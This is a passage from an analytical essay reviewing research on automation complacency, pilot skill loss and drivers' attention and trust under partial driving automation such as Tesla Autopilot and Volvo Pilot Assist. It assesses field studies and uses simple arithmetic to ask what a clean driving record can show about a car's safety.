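Looking at the gauges takes the operator's attention away from other tasks. In the 1992 experiment, each failure lasted ten seconds. With the better computer there were two failures every ten minutes, so a failure was present for 20 of every 600 seconds, and a look at a random moment had a 1 in 30 chance of finding it. With the worse computer there were seven, and the chance was about 1 in 9. If a single look is enough to spot a failure, checking the better computer's gauges was worthwhile only if missing a failure was at least 30 times as bad as taking one look's worth of attention away from the joystick and fuel. For the worse computer, missing a failure had to be only about 9 times as bad.

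The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the other tasks, but didn't say how much a missed failure would count against them. Moray's objection holds on this point, because without a stated penalty there is no correct amount of checking to compare theirs with.

The rule doesn't explain the main result, though. The varying group faced an average of 4.5 failures per block, while the two constant groups faced 2 and 7. If people had based their checking on the average failure rate alone, the varying group should have checked about as often as the constant groups or somewhere between them, but it caught far more failures than either. A defender of Moray could reply that checking an unpredictable machine also shows you which state it is in. That is a reasonable explanation for the varying group's extra checking, but it doesn't explain why the constant group with the less reliable computer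 missed most of its seven failures every ten minutes.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a more detailed cost model to earlier data from this kind of experiment. In this model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. (The simple rule gives the same result if missing a failure is worse than having to look 30 times, because looking is then worthwhile in every condition.) People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's best strategy, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient. The paper concludes that complacency did not cause their poor monitoring.

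The experiments show that people monitor consistent machines poorly, but are weaker evidence that experience gradually makes people stop looking. Eye-tracking research also complicates Moray's position. People watching a bank of dials tend to look more at the ones that change quickly, as an efficient observer would, but they also look more at dials that are noticeable or easy to look at. An operator may therefore neglect a gauge because it is in an awkward place.

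The objection is much less persuasive when a failure could kill people. Suppose, with invented figures, that an airliner's automatic speed control fails once in 10,000 landings, and that failing to notice leads to an accident costing $1 billion. A crew that never looks at the airspeed then has an expected loss of $100,000 per landing. Even if each glance took a dollar's worth of attention from other tasks, a hundred glances would take only $100 worth. If a cabin thermostat failed equally often and each failure caused $500 worth of complaints, the expected loss would be five cents per landing, and the crew would be right to ignore the thermostat.

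### Two accidents

Three passengers died when Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco in July 2013, after its crew let the speed fall too low. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. With those settings, the automatic throttle stopped controlling the speed, but the pilot believed it was still doing so. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the falling airspeed in time to recover.

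American investigators attributed the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed to expectations, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The automatic throttle normally held the speed, so checking the speed seemed less urgent than correcting the approach. The crew stopped checking it when the throttle was no longer working as they expected.

In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were distracted by a landing-gear light that hadn't come on. While they were trying to find out why, the autopilot stopped holding their altitude, probably because someone had nudged the control column. The plane descended slowly into the Florida Everglades, and about 100 people died.

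Both accidents look very much like the laboratory result, in which a manual task drew attention away from the automated one. They can't show how common this is, because investigators don't write reports about crews who notice the low airspeed and add power in time.

### Losing practice

Bainbridge also predicted that operators would lose the skills they need for taking over. The worry is about years of automation, since a few minutes don't seem to do any harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between ten minutes of manual control and ten minutes with one task automated, and performed about as well as before when they took the task back.

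Researchers tested this on 16 airline pilots in the 747-400 simulator that Casner and Schooler had used. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they at least sometimes practised without either the autopilot or the flight director, which shows a pilot how to move the controls. The group still flew an approach accurately without these aids, missing none of 48 assigned altitudes and three of 48 assigned speeds. They had more trouble holding their speed when they had to abandon a landing, which is a busier manoeuvre.

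The mental work of flying was harder for the pilots. None of them had recently practised navigating with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer. When they had to do so, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots could still operate the equipment, but their mistakes mostly came from losing track of where they were and what had to happen next.

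The researchers also disabled the aircraft's automatic warnings and made some of the instruments fail. The pilots almost always said that something was wrong but were less successful at identifying the problem. When an altimeter gave false readings, five of the 16 didn't check it against the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to trigger the warning that the aircraft was about to stall, and one triggered it 13 times.

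In this experiment, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on and about 7 per cent of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. The earlier experiment had compared two kinds of automation, which may be why it found no such difference. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates gradually lose the ability to navigate without it.

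That explanation is plausible, but nobody had tested these pilots at the start of their careers. Some may always have been weak navigators, and perhaps weak navigators are also more prone to mind-wandering. With only 16 pilots, the true correlations could easily be much smaller. The comparison between skills is more convincing, because the same pilots flew well by hand and navigated badly. It also fits an older experiment in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months and lost much more of their procedural knowledge than of their control of the aircraft.

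For supervision, keeping track of the route is a worse skill to lose than handling the controls. A pilot who is slightly clumsy with the controls can still notice that the computer is flying to the wrong place, but one who has lost track of the route might not, and so may not know to take over.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments in 2014 to compare the effects of automation during routine operation and when it fails. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping with a failure. These drawbacks were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose or carry out actions, as autopilots and Level 2 cars do.

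This trade-off may not apply everywhere. In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that they did not find it among licensed operators in full-scale simulators of nuclear control rooms. Professional operators work in teams, with procedures and alarms designed to help them recover, while many of the pooled experiments tested people on simplified tasks they had just learned. Car drivers use professional-grade machinery, but usually with no more training than the laboratory participants had.

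Bainbridge recommends keeping operators in practice rather than removing them, by giving them some time at the controls in every shift, or simulator practice if that isn't possible. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. Casner and Schooler mention a cheaper measure from an earlier experiment by Casner, in which even perfunctory conversation between pilots about where they were and where they were going reversed the loss of awareness that came with automated navigation. Removing the supervisor is therefore not the only response to poor supervision, although a driver alone in a car has nobody to talk to.

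People who supervise a machine do not necessarily want to let it run unsupervised. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge also cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer's as well. Bainbridge thought that skilled workers value being able to run the process themselves, partly because their status depends on it. Airline pilots have a similar interest in staying in the cockpit. Most drivers have no such stake in driving, so years of experience with autopilots could make pilots less willing than drivers to accept an unsupervised machine.

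## How drivers' attention changes over weeks of using partial automation

Researchers test whether drivers supervise worse over weeks by lending them cars fitted with cameras and recording how they drive for a month or two. These field studies are less controlled than simulator studies, because drivers choose their own routes and decide when to use the automation. But only a study this long can distinguish a lasting change in supervision from the vigilance decrement, which wears off between drives.

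### Ten drivers in a Volvo

The best-known result comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane centring. Drivers counted as disengaged if they were handling a phone or the car's electronics, or had both hands off the wheel. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to be disengaged. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less often.

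The correction at the top of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that the study's ten Volvo drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The original version, announced in November 2020, also included ten drivers in a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control but no lane centring, and it found that the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month. IIHS then found errors in how analysts had labelled the Volvo drivers' behaviour. The team relabelled all the Volvo footage and dropped the Evoque drivers, whose footage had not gone through the same checks.

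The second figure probably compares Pilot Assist with manual driving, rather than the end of the month with the beginning. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same ten people, found that the odds of driving with both hands off in the second two weeks were 9.6 times those in the first two weeks and 17.4 times those in manual driving. IIHS's original article also used manual driving as the comparison for its hands-off figure, which was then 12.

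Drivers rarely took both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on. They did so for 0.5 per cent of the time in the first fortnight and 6.2 per cent in the second. The ten drivers produced only about one hour of usable Pilot Assist footage in the second fortnight, so the widely cited increase is based on roughly four minutes of hands-off video. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the multiple of 17.4 runs from 3.4 to 88.

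### Nineteen more drivers

In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) added 19 people to the original ten. Volvo's dealers had updated the cars' software twice during the project without a request from the researchers, so the team divided the drivers into three groups. Group A, the original ten, drove before either update, group B after the first, and group C after both. The table shows the percentage of time on highways spent on distracting activities such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

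| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist footage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 25.9 |

Groups A and B behaved as the first premise predicts. They started out more careful with Pilot Assist on than when they drove themselves, but by the second fortnight their distraction with the system on had more than tripled. Some of the increase may have come from getting used to a borrowed car full of cameras, which would also affect manual driving. Group A's distraction rose by 13.1 percentage points with Pilot Assist and by 4.7 points without it, which leaves 8.4 points that familiarity with the car doesn't explain. The same subtraction gives 20.5 points for group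 B, although that increase amounts to about nine minutes of eating and grooming in total across ten people.

For group C, the subtraction gives slightly less than zero. These drivers were distracted for over 30 per cent of their time with Pilot Assist from the start, about twice as much as in manual driving, and this share hardly changed. Group C therefore lacked the careful early period we would expect if people relaxed gradually as they got used to the system. It also supplied 82 per cent of the Pilot Assist footage, so most of the evidence in this study comes from people whose attention did not get worse over the month.

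It is hard to say why group C was different, because the recruitment, training and software had all changed. The researchers had started recruiting people who drove at least 100 miles a week on highways, and the software was newer. In training, groups A and B heard material from Volvo that stressed the system's limitations, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher use it before trying it. Reagan and colleagues favour the highway driving as an explanation, since Pilot Assist works well on highways.

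A two-week average could hide a gradual decline in attention. In the first two weeks, each driver in group C produced an average of two hours of Pilot Assist footage, whereas each driver in group A produced about 16 minutes in the whole month. If attention declines with hours of use, it seems quite possible that group C went through the entire decline in its first few commutes. But the training could also explain the result, and this would be worse for the on-ramp hypothesis, because drivers who relaxed because an expert had just praised the system would not have learned to relax by supervising it.

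### Learning the timing of the alerts

The clearest evidence of learning comes from *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), which followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system monitored their attention by measuring torque, the turning force of their hands on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, a grey icon and a flashing blue light appeared on the central screen. If the driver still did nothing, the icon turned red and the car sounded a tone, then two tones. Finally, it sounded a continuous alarm, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

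The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent, while escalated warnings per 1,000 miles fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how long they had before the alerts became unpleasant. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended.

Mueller and colleagues examined what drivers were doing during the initial reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of this time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent doing things unrelated to driving. This is behavioural adaptation in the sense used earlier, because Tesla presumably did not intend drivers to learn from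 the reminders how long they could safely ignore the wheel.

However, the researchers coded behaviour only around the alerts, so the study can't show whether drivers watched the road less over whole journeys. The causes of the alerts also changed. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of the alerts but weren't turning it hard enough. By the fourth week, this was true of only 43 per cent. Part of the apparent change in behaviour could therefore have arisen because a larger share of the later alerts were responses to real lapses rather than false alarms.

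The figures for severe lapses depend heavily on one driver. Of the 72 warnings that escalated, 16 ended in a lockout, and that driver caused 12 of those. Three others caused the remaining four, and ten drivers were never locked out. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but the drop may reflect how that driver learned more than how drivers learn in general.

### Newcomers and owners

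The largest field study found no decline in drivers' attention. For *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a report for the American road-safety regulator, Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) lent cars from five manufacturers to 120 people near Washington for four weeks each. The participants drove 216,585 miles, about a third of them with automated steering and speed control both on. Analysts watched 15-second clips and noted whether the driver was doing anything besides driving. Drivers did nothing besides drive in 40 per cent of clips with both features on and 34 per cent with both off. The difference just missed statistical significance, and the pattern did not change from week to week.

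Drivers also did not misuse the systems more as time went on, for instance by taking both hands off the wheel or using the systems in the rain. Their trust in the automated speed control rose slightly over the month, from 5.6 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, but drivers who trusted it more were no more likely to misuse it. These results do not fit the expectation that supervision worsens as trust grows.

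The study defined non-driving tasks very broadly. The two most common were talking to a passenger and checking or adjusting the instrument panel, but a driver who checks the panel to see if lane centring is still on is supervising the car. Hand position is also an unreliable measure of attention. A few drivers ignored alerts to test how long the system would steer by itself, but they did this in light traffic with their eyes on the road, often with their hands hovering near the wheel. Glances are harder to misread. While drivers were doing another task, their eyes were off the road 13.2 per cent of the time with both features on and 11.7 per cent with both off, which was not a significant difference.

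People who own such cars seem to behave differently from people who borrow them. *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019), from the AAA Foundation, an American motoring organisation's research charity, compared 120 borrowers, apparently the same ones, with 30 owners whom researchers had followed for about a year. When the owners had both features on, their odds of doing something else with their eyes or hands were 80 per cent higher than when they drove manually. They also looked away more often and for longer. The borrowers, by contrast, were more distracted when they drove manually.

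The researchers suggest that borrowers were still in a "novelty phase", learning and testing the system, while the owners had come to rely on it too much. This would reconcile the two results, but it relies on comparing different people. The owners had bought the technology and had no formal training in it, while the borrowers had been taught how it worked. Perhaps people who like to do other things at the wheel are also more likely to buy a car that steers itself.

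A later AAA Foundation study, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), avoided this problem by testing the same 30 people twice. The participants, who were new to Level 2 automation, drove two stretches of highway, one more demanding than the other, both with and without the automation. They then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks and repeated the test. During each test they also had to respond to a signal, and the researchers used their responses to estimate how much attention the driving took.

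At first, drivers seemed to pay more attention to the road with the automation on than without it. After weeks of practice, their attention under automation had fallen, but only on the easier stretch of road. Over those weeks, the cars also gave warnings more often, and drivers said they were increasingly comfortable not monitoring the system closely. They also did more unrelated things at the wheel, whether the automation was on or off. The researchers concluded that this increase might reflect growing comfort in the car rather than reliance on automation.

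The measure of attention in this study can be interpreted in more than one way. In the on-road experiment described earlier, Biondi and colleagues found that people got worse at a detection task under partial automation, and took this as a sign of fading vigilance. The AAA researchers took the responses in their own first test as a sign that drivers were concentrating on the road. A slow response could mean either, so researchers need other evidence, such as where the driver was looking, to tell which.

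### What Tesla owners look at

MIT researchers have recorded Tesla owners in their own cars. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* analysed 290 non-emergency cases of drivers switching Autopilot off, and found that glances away from the road were longer while Autopilot was on. ScienceAlert reports that 22 per cent of those glances lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4 per cent with Autopilot off. Most were at the large central screen.

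The true gap is probably smaller, because the manual driving in this comparison came right after the driver had taken over. Drivers presumably often took over because something ahead needed attention, so they would have watched the road more than they usually do when driving manually.

The change also happens very fast. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) examined whether 16 Tesla owners became less engaged the longer Autopilot stayed on. It found that they looked down and at the central screen more, and drove hands-free more, immediately after switching it on. The vigilance decrement can't explain a change this quick. The owners may have learned over months that they could look away, or they may have done it from the first day. *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (Gaspar and Carney, 2019) gives some support to the second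 possibility. Its ten participants drove a Tesla for only a week and already took longer single glances away from the road with Autopilot on.

Another MIT paper, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), reached the much more reassuring conclusion that the drivers it studied maintained "functional vigilance", meaning roughly that they were attentive when it mattered. These drivers used Autopilot for 34.8 per cent of their miles. The researchers examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off, identified 8,729 "tricky situations" and judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded to it in time.

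This can be true even if the glance data are right. A driver who looks at the screen for three seconds on an empty road, and looks up well before the next junction, does badly on measures of glances but well on measures of how she handles tricky situations. Moray's defence of operators who seldom check a reliable gauge applies to her. But the researchers drew their tricky situations from moments when Autopilot was switched off. If a driver missed a hazard and the car dealt with it, Autopilot would have stayed on and the moment would not have been in the sample. The study is therefore good evidence that drivers often took over competently, but it doesn't reliably measure how often they failed to take over when they should have.

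### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up two comparisons. Some studies compare a driver's attention with the automation on and off, while others compare her attention in the first week and the fourth. The first premise is about the change over weeks. The studies of Tesla owners and group C mostly show that people pay less attention with the automation on, but this could be true from the first day without getting worse over time.

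The evidence that drivers attend less with the automation on is fairly good, at least for owners and frequent highway drivers. It would be stronger if drivers didn't choose when to use the automation, because they tend to switch it on when the road is easy, and they might have been distracted then anyway. Russell and colleagues adjusted their comparison for traffic, weather and type of road, and found no increase in distraction. Reagan and colleagues restricted theirs to highways but did not adjust for traffic.

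Small differences in analysis can also change the findings. Russell and colleagues found no significant relationship between automation and the rate of crashes and near-crashes, but the AAA Foundation's 2019 analysis, apparently of the same drives, found a significantly higher rate with the automation on. Neither result deserves much weight, because there were only a few dozen such events.

Evidence that attention declines over weeks is weaker. Groups A and B became more distracted, but that finding comes from a few hours of footage. The 14 Autopilot drivers lapsed more often but for shorter periods, and the AAA newcomers paid less attention only on easy roads. Attention did not change among the 120 borrowers or in group C. People might behave well for longer in a car borrowed for a study than in their own.

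The first premise is probably true of some drivers in their first weeks. They start out unusually careful because the system is new to them, then relax, which would explain why the same drivers could look more attentive under automation at first and less so later. But losing this extra caution is a smaller change than the premise implies. Group A ended the month distracted for 18.8 per cent of the time with Pilot Assist and 16.8 per cent without it, so these drivers had mostly returned to their usual habits. Those habits may still be too lax for supervising a machine that can stop steering with little warning.

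The next step in the on-ramp hypothesis is that inattentive drivers miss failures that would have lowered their opinion of the car. None of these studies shows whether that happened.

### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers have responded to inattentive drivers by monitoring them. A torque sensor does this cheaply, but it measures force on the steering wheel, which is only loosely related to attention. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel before about half of the initial reminders. They sometimes stopped the alerts by nudging the wheel with a knee, and quite often by turning a small dial on it. The reminder could also briefly draw drivers' eyes off the road. They looked at the road 77 per cent of the time just before an initial reminder and 56 per cent of the time during it, because they looked at the central screen to read the message.

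In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that if you teach people that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "then that's exactly what they'll do."

A camera aimed at the driver's face can detect inattention that a torque check may miss, such as when someone rests one hand on the wheel while reading a phone in her lap. IIHS's *automation safeguards test and rating protocol* tests eye, head and hand tracking separately, and checks what happens when something covers the camera. But Mueller and colleagues point out that no system on the market can tell what a driver is thinking about. A driver who looks straight at a lorry's brake lights while thinking about work can therefore go undetected.

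Volvo's second software update made the hands-on-wheel warning stricter, with an icon that turned from amber to red and more insistent tones. Only group C drove with this version. When these drivers took both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on, they put one back after about four seconds on average, while group A had averaged 11 seconds by the second fortnight. Volvo's representatives thought the shorter episodes were consistent with the update's purpose. But group C also spent a third of its time distracted. The alerts may have brought drivers' hands back to the wheel without bringing back their attention, but group C differed in other ways too, so it is impossible to be sure.

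The Tesla results fit the same pattern. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) conclude in the journal version of their paper that robust safeguards can shape safer driving. The fall in escalated warnings shows that drivers respond to consequences, but it is better evidence of compliance than of attention, since drivers complied faster while looking away more. Mueller said in the IIHS summary that better safeguards were needed to turn the change in behaviour into more attentive driving. A proper test would randomly assign drivers to stricter or more lenient alerts, with the same car and training, and measure how many hazards they noticed. It should include camera-based alerts, because alerts that respond to where drivers look might work better than alerts that respond to their hands.

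Another approach is to give drivers something to do. Some systems keep lane centring on while the driver steers a little within the lane, and others stop it as soon as she turns the wheel. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners of both kinds. They watched videos, filmed from the driver's seat, in which the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Owners of systems that allow some steering were 40 per cent less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48 per cent less likely when the pickup was weaving. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about their hands.

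Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that people hesitate to steer if it means having to switch the system back on. Ford and Nissan allow shared steering while General Motors and Tesla do not, and each pair includes one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel, so hands-free rules alone can't explain the result. But owners chose their brands, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and they were predicting their own behaviour, which is a weak guide to what they would do on the road. Mueller's explanation is consistent with the cockpit experiments, in which people neglected the automated task and attended to the ones they did by hand.

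Monitoring might also make driverless cars more appealing without increasing drivers' trust in the technology. A driver who is tired of alerts could want a car that doesn't need her attention. This effect is probably weak for ordinary reminders, which Mueller and colleagues say regular users find only mildly annoying. Lockouts bother them much more, but most of the drivers in the Tesla study never experienced one.

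## When a driver's trust is warranted and when it is not

A driver who reads her email while the car steers may trust the car, or she may just be bored. The second and third premises of the on-ramp hypothesis are that trust itself grows as people use supervised automation, and that it ends up higher than the evidence warrants.

Lee and See use the word calibration for how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do, and resolution for how finely that trust varies with differences in capability. A driver whose trust has poor resolution would trust a car that makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles almost as much as one that makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000. Trust can also be slow to follow changing conditions, and Lee and See call its responsiveness to such changes temporal specificity. A driver whose trust has high temporal specificity trusts the lane centring less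 as soon as snow covers the lane markings.

A driver's trust can match a car's trustworthiness by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) takes a stricter standard from research on automation, under which trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. A driver who trusts an excellent car because she admires the company's chief executive doesn't meet this standard. Researchers usually test it by changing a system's reliability and measuring whether people's reliance changes to match. People in the flight-simulator experiment described earlier did poorly on such a test, since they supervised a less reliable computer no better than a more reliable one.

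### How quickly trust grows

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. Each driver read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust followed the power law of learning, a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. In its simplest form,

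gap after n drives = gap after the first drive × n^(−c)

where the gap is the distance between the driver's current trust and the level at which it will settle, and c sets how fast the gap closes. If c were 1, a fifth of the gap would remain after five drives. In the study, trust settled at a relatively high level after the fifth drive, by which time the drivers had covered 185 km in about three and a half hours. It did not fall afterwards.

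So the second premise was true of these drivers only for their first few hours. Lane centring takes over more of the driving than adaptive cruise control does, so drivers may need longer to decide how much to trust it. But if trust in it grows along the same curve, owners develop most of their trust soon after buying the car, and years of further supervision add little.

Mild failures also reduce trust less than one might expect. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, ran two experiments with a simulated Level 3 car that overtook slower traffic by itself while participants played a game on a tablet. After each overtake, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. About halfway through the drive, the car malfunctioned for some of them. It signalled, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. In the second experiment, half of the participants had learned beforehand what causes such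 malfunctions and had experienced one during practice.

| Group | Start | Before malfunction | Just after | One overtake later | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, no malfunction | 4.88 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Second, not forewarned, no malfunction | 5.66 | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
| Second, not forewarned, malfunction | 4.95 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
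| Second, forewarned, no malfunction | 5.13 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |
| Second, forewarned, malfunction | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Trust fell by about half a point after the malfunction in the first experiment and in the group without a forewarning, but it recovered by the next overtake. It hardly changed among forewarned participants. By the end, people who had seen the car malfunction trusted it about as much as people who had not. The experiments had only 31 and 47 participants, so they could have missed a small lasting effect.

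Requests to take over also lowered trust. The first caused a brief dip. The second came at the end of the first experiment, and trust in the group that had seen no malfunction dropped from 5.72 to 5.02, close to where it had started. There was almost no driving left for it to recover.

The effect of a fright on a real motorway can last longer. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a Tesla driver whose car braked from 80 miles an hour to about 40 for no visible reason, in perfect weather. The driver stopped using Autopilot for "the next month or so", which suggests they later went back to it.

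Drivers' expectations may affect their trust more than whether the system fails. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral dissertation, describes a simulator experiment in which 51 people drove 56 km of motorway three times over six weeks, all with the same adaptive cruise control. One group read a correct description of the system, another read a description that left out its problems, and a third read about extra problems that never occurred. Trust grew steadily in the correctly informed group. It started lower in the group that expected extra problems, then grew in the same way. In the group that had not been told about the problems, trust fell from drive to drive and did not recover.

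This fits poorly with a simple version of the second premise, because all three groups used the same machine for the same length of time. Trust grew when the machine performed as well as people had expected or better, and fell when it performed worse.

Participants also had a second task on a screen, and the correctly informed drivers did less of it when they saw a situation that the system might not handle. Those who had read about the imaginary problems were already less alert to them by the second drive. Similarly, the 15 drivers on the real road tended to forget limitations that they had read about in the manual but never encountered. A driver can therefore report the same level of trust on a questionnaire while that trust becomes less warranted, because she is forgetting the reasons for caution.

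Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, also found that experience tends to override instruction. Their 84 participants were introduced to a simulated Level 3 car through a video, one of two virtual-reality lessons, or not at all. The introductions raised trust at first, but after three rounds of handing control back and forth, the other groups had caught up with the group that had the most realistic lesson.

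### What a clean record proves

Whether 185 km of good driving justifies high trust is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose that a car has a chance p of a dangerous failure in any given mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

A clean record is good evidence against a given failure rate if a car with that rate would rarely produce such a record. A car that fails at a rate of p per mile has a probability of e^(−pn) of driving n miles without a failure. If "rarely" means 5 per cent of the time, then e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives pn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n clean miles, a driver can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n per mile.

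| Clean miles | Failure rates they rule out | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 115 (185 km) | More than one per 38 miles | Trust in adaptive cruise control levels off |
| 10,000 | More than one per 3,333 miles | Most of a year's driving for many Americans |
| 1.5 million | More than one per 500,000 miles | Roughly the American rate of police-reported crashes |
| 275 million | More than one per 92 million miles | The American rate of road deaths in 2013 |

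The last row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They estimated that 100 test cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles an hour for about 12 and a half years to cover the distance, without a fatal crash.

An owner who drives 13,000 miles a year would need about 115 years without a crash to show that her car crashes less often than human drivers do. After 10,000 miles without a crash, she can rule out only crash rates at least 150 times the human rate. Her own experience alone therefore can't warrant the belief that the car is as safe as a human driver, however smoothly it has driven.

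A driver usually has evidence beyond her own year of supervising the car. Thousands of people own the same model, and their combined record might justify a great deal of trust, although that trust would be based on published figures rather than her own experience. Small mistakes are also informative because they are far more common than crashes. If small and serious errors have the same causes, 10,000 miles without drifting or braking late is some evidence that a serious error is less likely. But the causes may differ, so a car that keeps perfectly to its lane every day could still fail to recognise a lorry parked across it.

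The calculation can also overstate how much trust is warranted. If the 10,000 miles are the same commute driven 400 times, they provide little evidence of how the system performs on other roads. A software update may also make the earlier miles irrelevant.

By the same reasoning, participants in the experiments by Kraus et al. seem to have regained trust rather too quickly. The drive in the first experiment was 23 miles long, and a car that malfunctions less than once in 450 miles has under a 5 per cent chance of malfunctioning over that distance. Participants who saw a malfunction therefore had good evidence that the car malfunctioned more often than that. However, the car had parked itself safely. It is reasonable to trust a car that often stops if it always stops in a safe place, and the stops would mostly be an inconvenience to its owner.

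### Failures that the driver prevents

The 3/n rule takes for granted that a clean record belongs to the car. A supervised car's record belongs to the car and the driver together, because the driver corrects some of the errors before they do any damage:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver fails to correct

Imagine a supervised car that crashes once every 5 million miles, a tenth as often as the average American driver. If its drivers correct 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, the car makes such an error every 50,000 miles, and without supervision it would crash ten times as often as the average driver. If they correct only 90 of every 100, the car makes one every 500,000 miles, and unsupervised it would be about as safe as the average driver. The crash record is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how often drivers correct the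 car's errors.

A more skilled supervisor makes a car's automation look better. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites interviews with 26 professional safety drivers who had learned to brake, steer or take over early to compensate for bad software. It also cites the sociologist Jack Stilgoe's point that such workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators.

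A driver who brakes because the car hasn't knows that she did so, but she may not see it as a reason to trust the car less. In the interviews analysed by Suryana and colleagues, one Tesla driver described braking by hand when the car approached a stop sign too fast, and added that they had "never felt unsafe". Drivers said they felt safe in 54 of the extracted passages, and in 13 of these the car had not done what they wanted. They still noticed its behaviour, since in all 37 passages where they felt unsafe, the car had also failed to do what they wanted.

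This complicates the causal sequence behind the on-ramp hypothesis, in which inattentive drivers come to trust a car too much because they miss its failures. An inattentive driver is unlikely to miss a serious error, because nobody corrects it before its effects become obvious. An attentive driver corrects the error early and so thinks little happened.

Takeovers can also make a car look worse than it is. A driver who brakes for a stop sign never finds out whether the car would have stopped by itself a second later. Manufacturers can record the takeover and simulate what would have happened without it, but owners can't.

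### What owners believe

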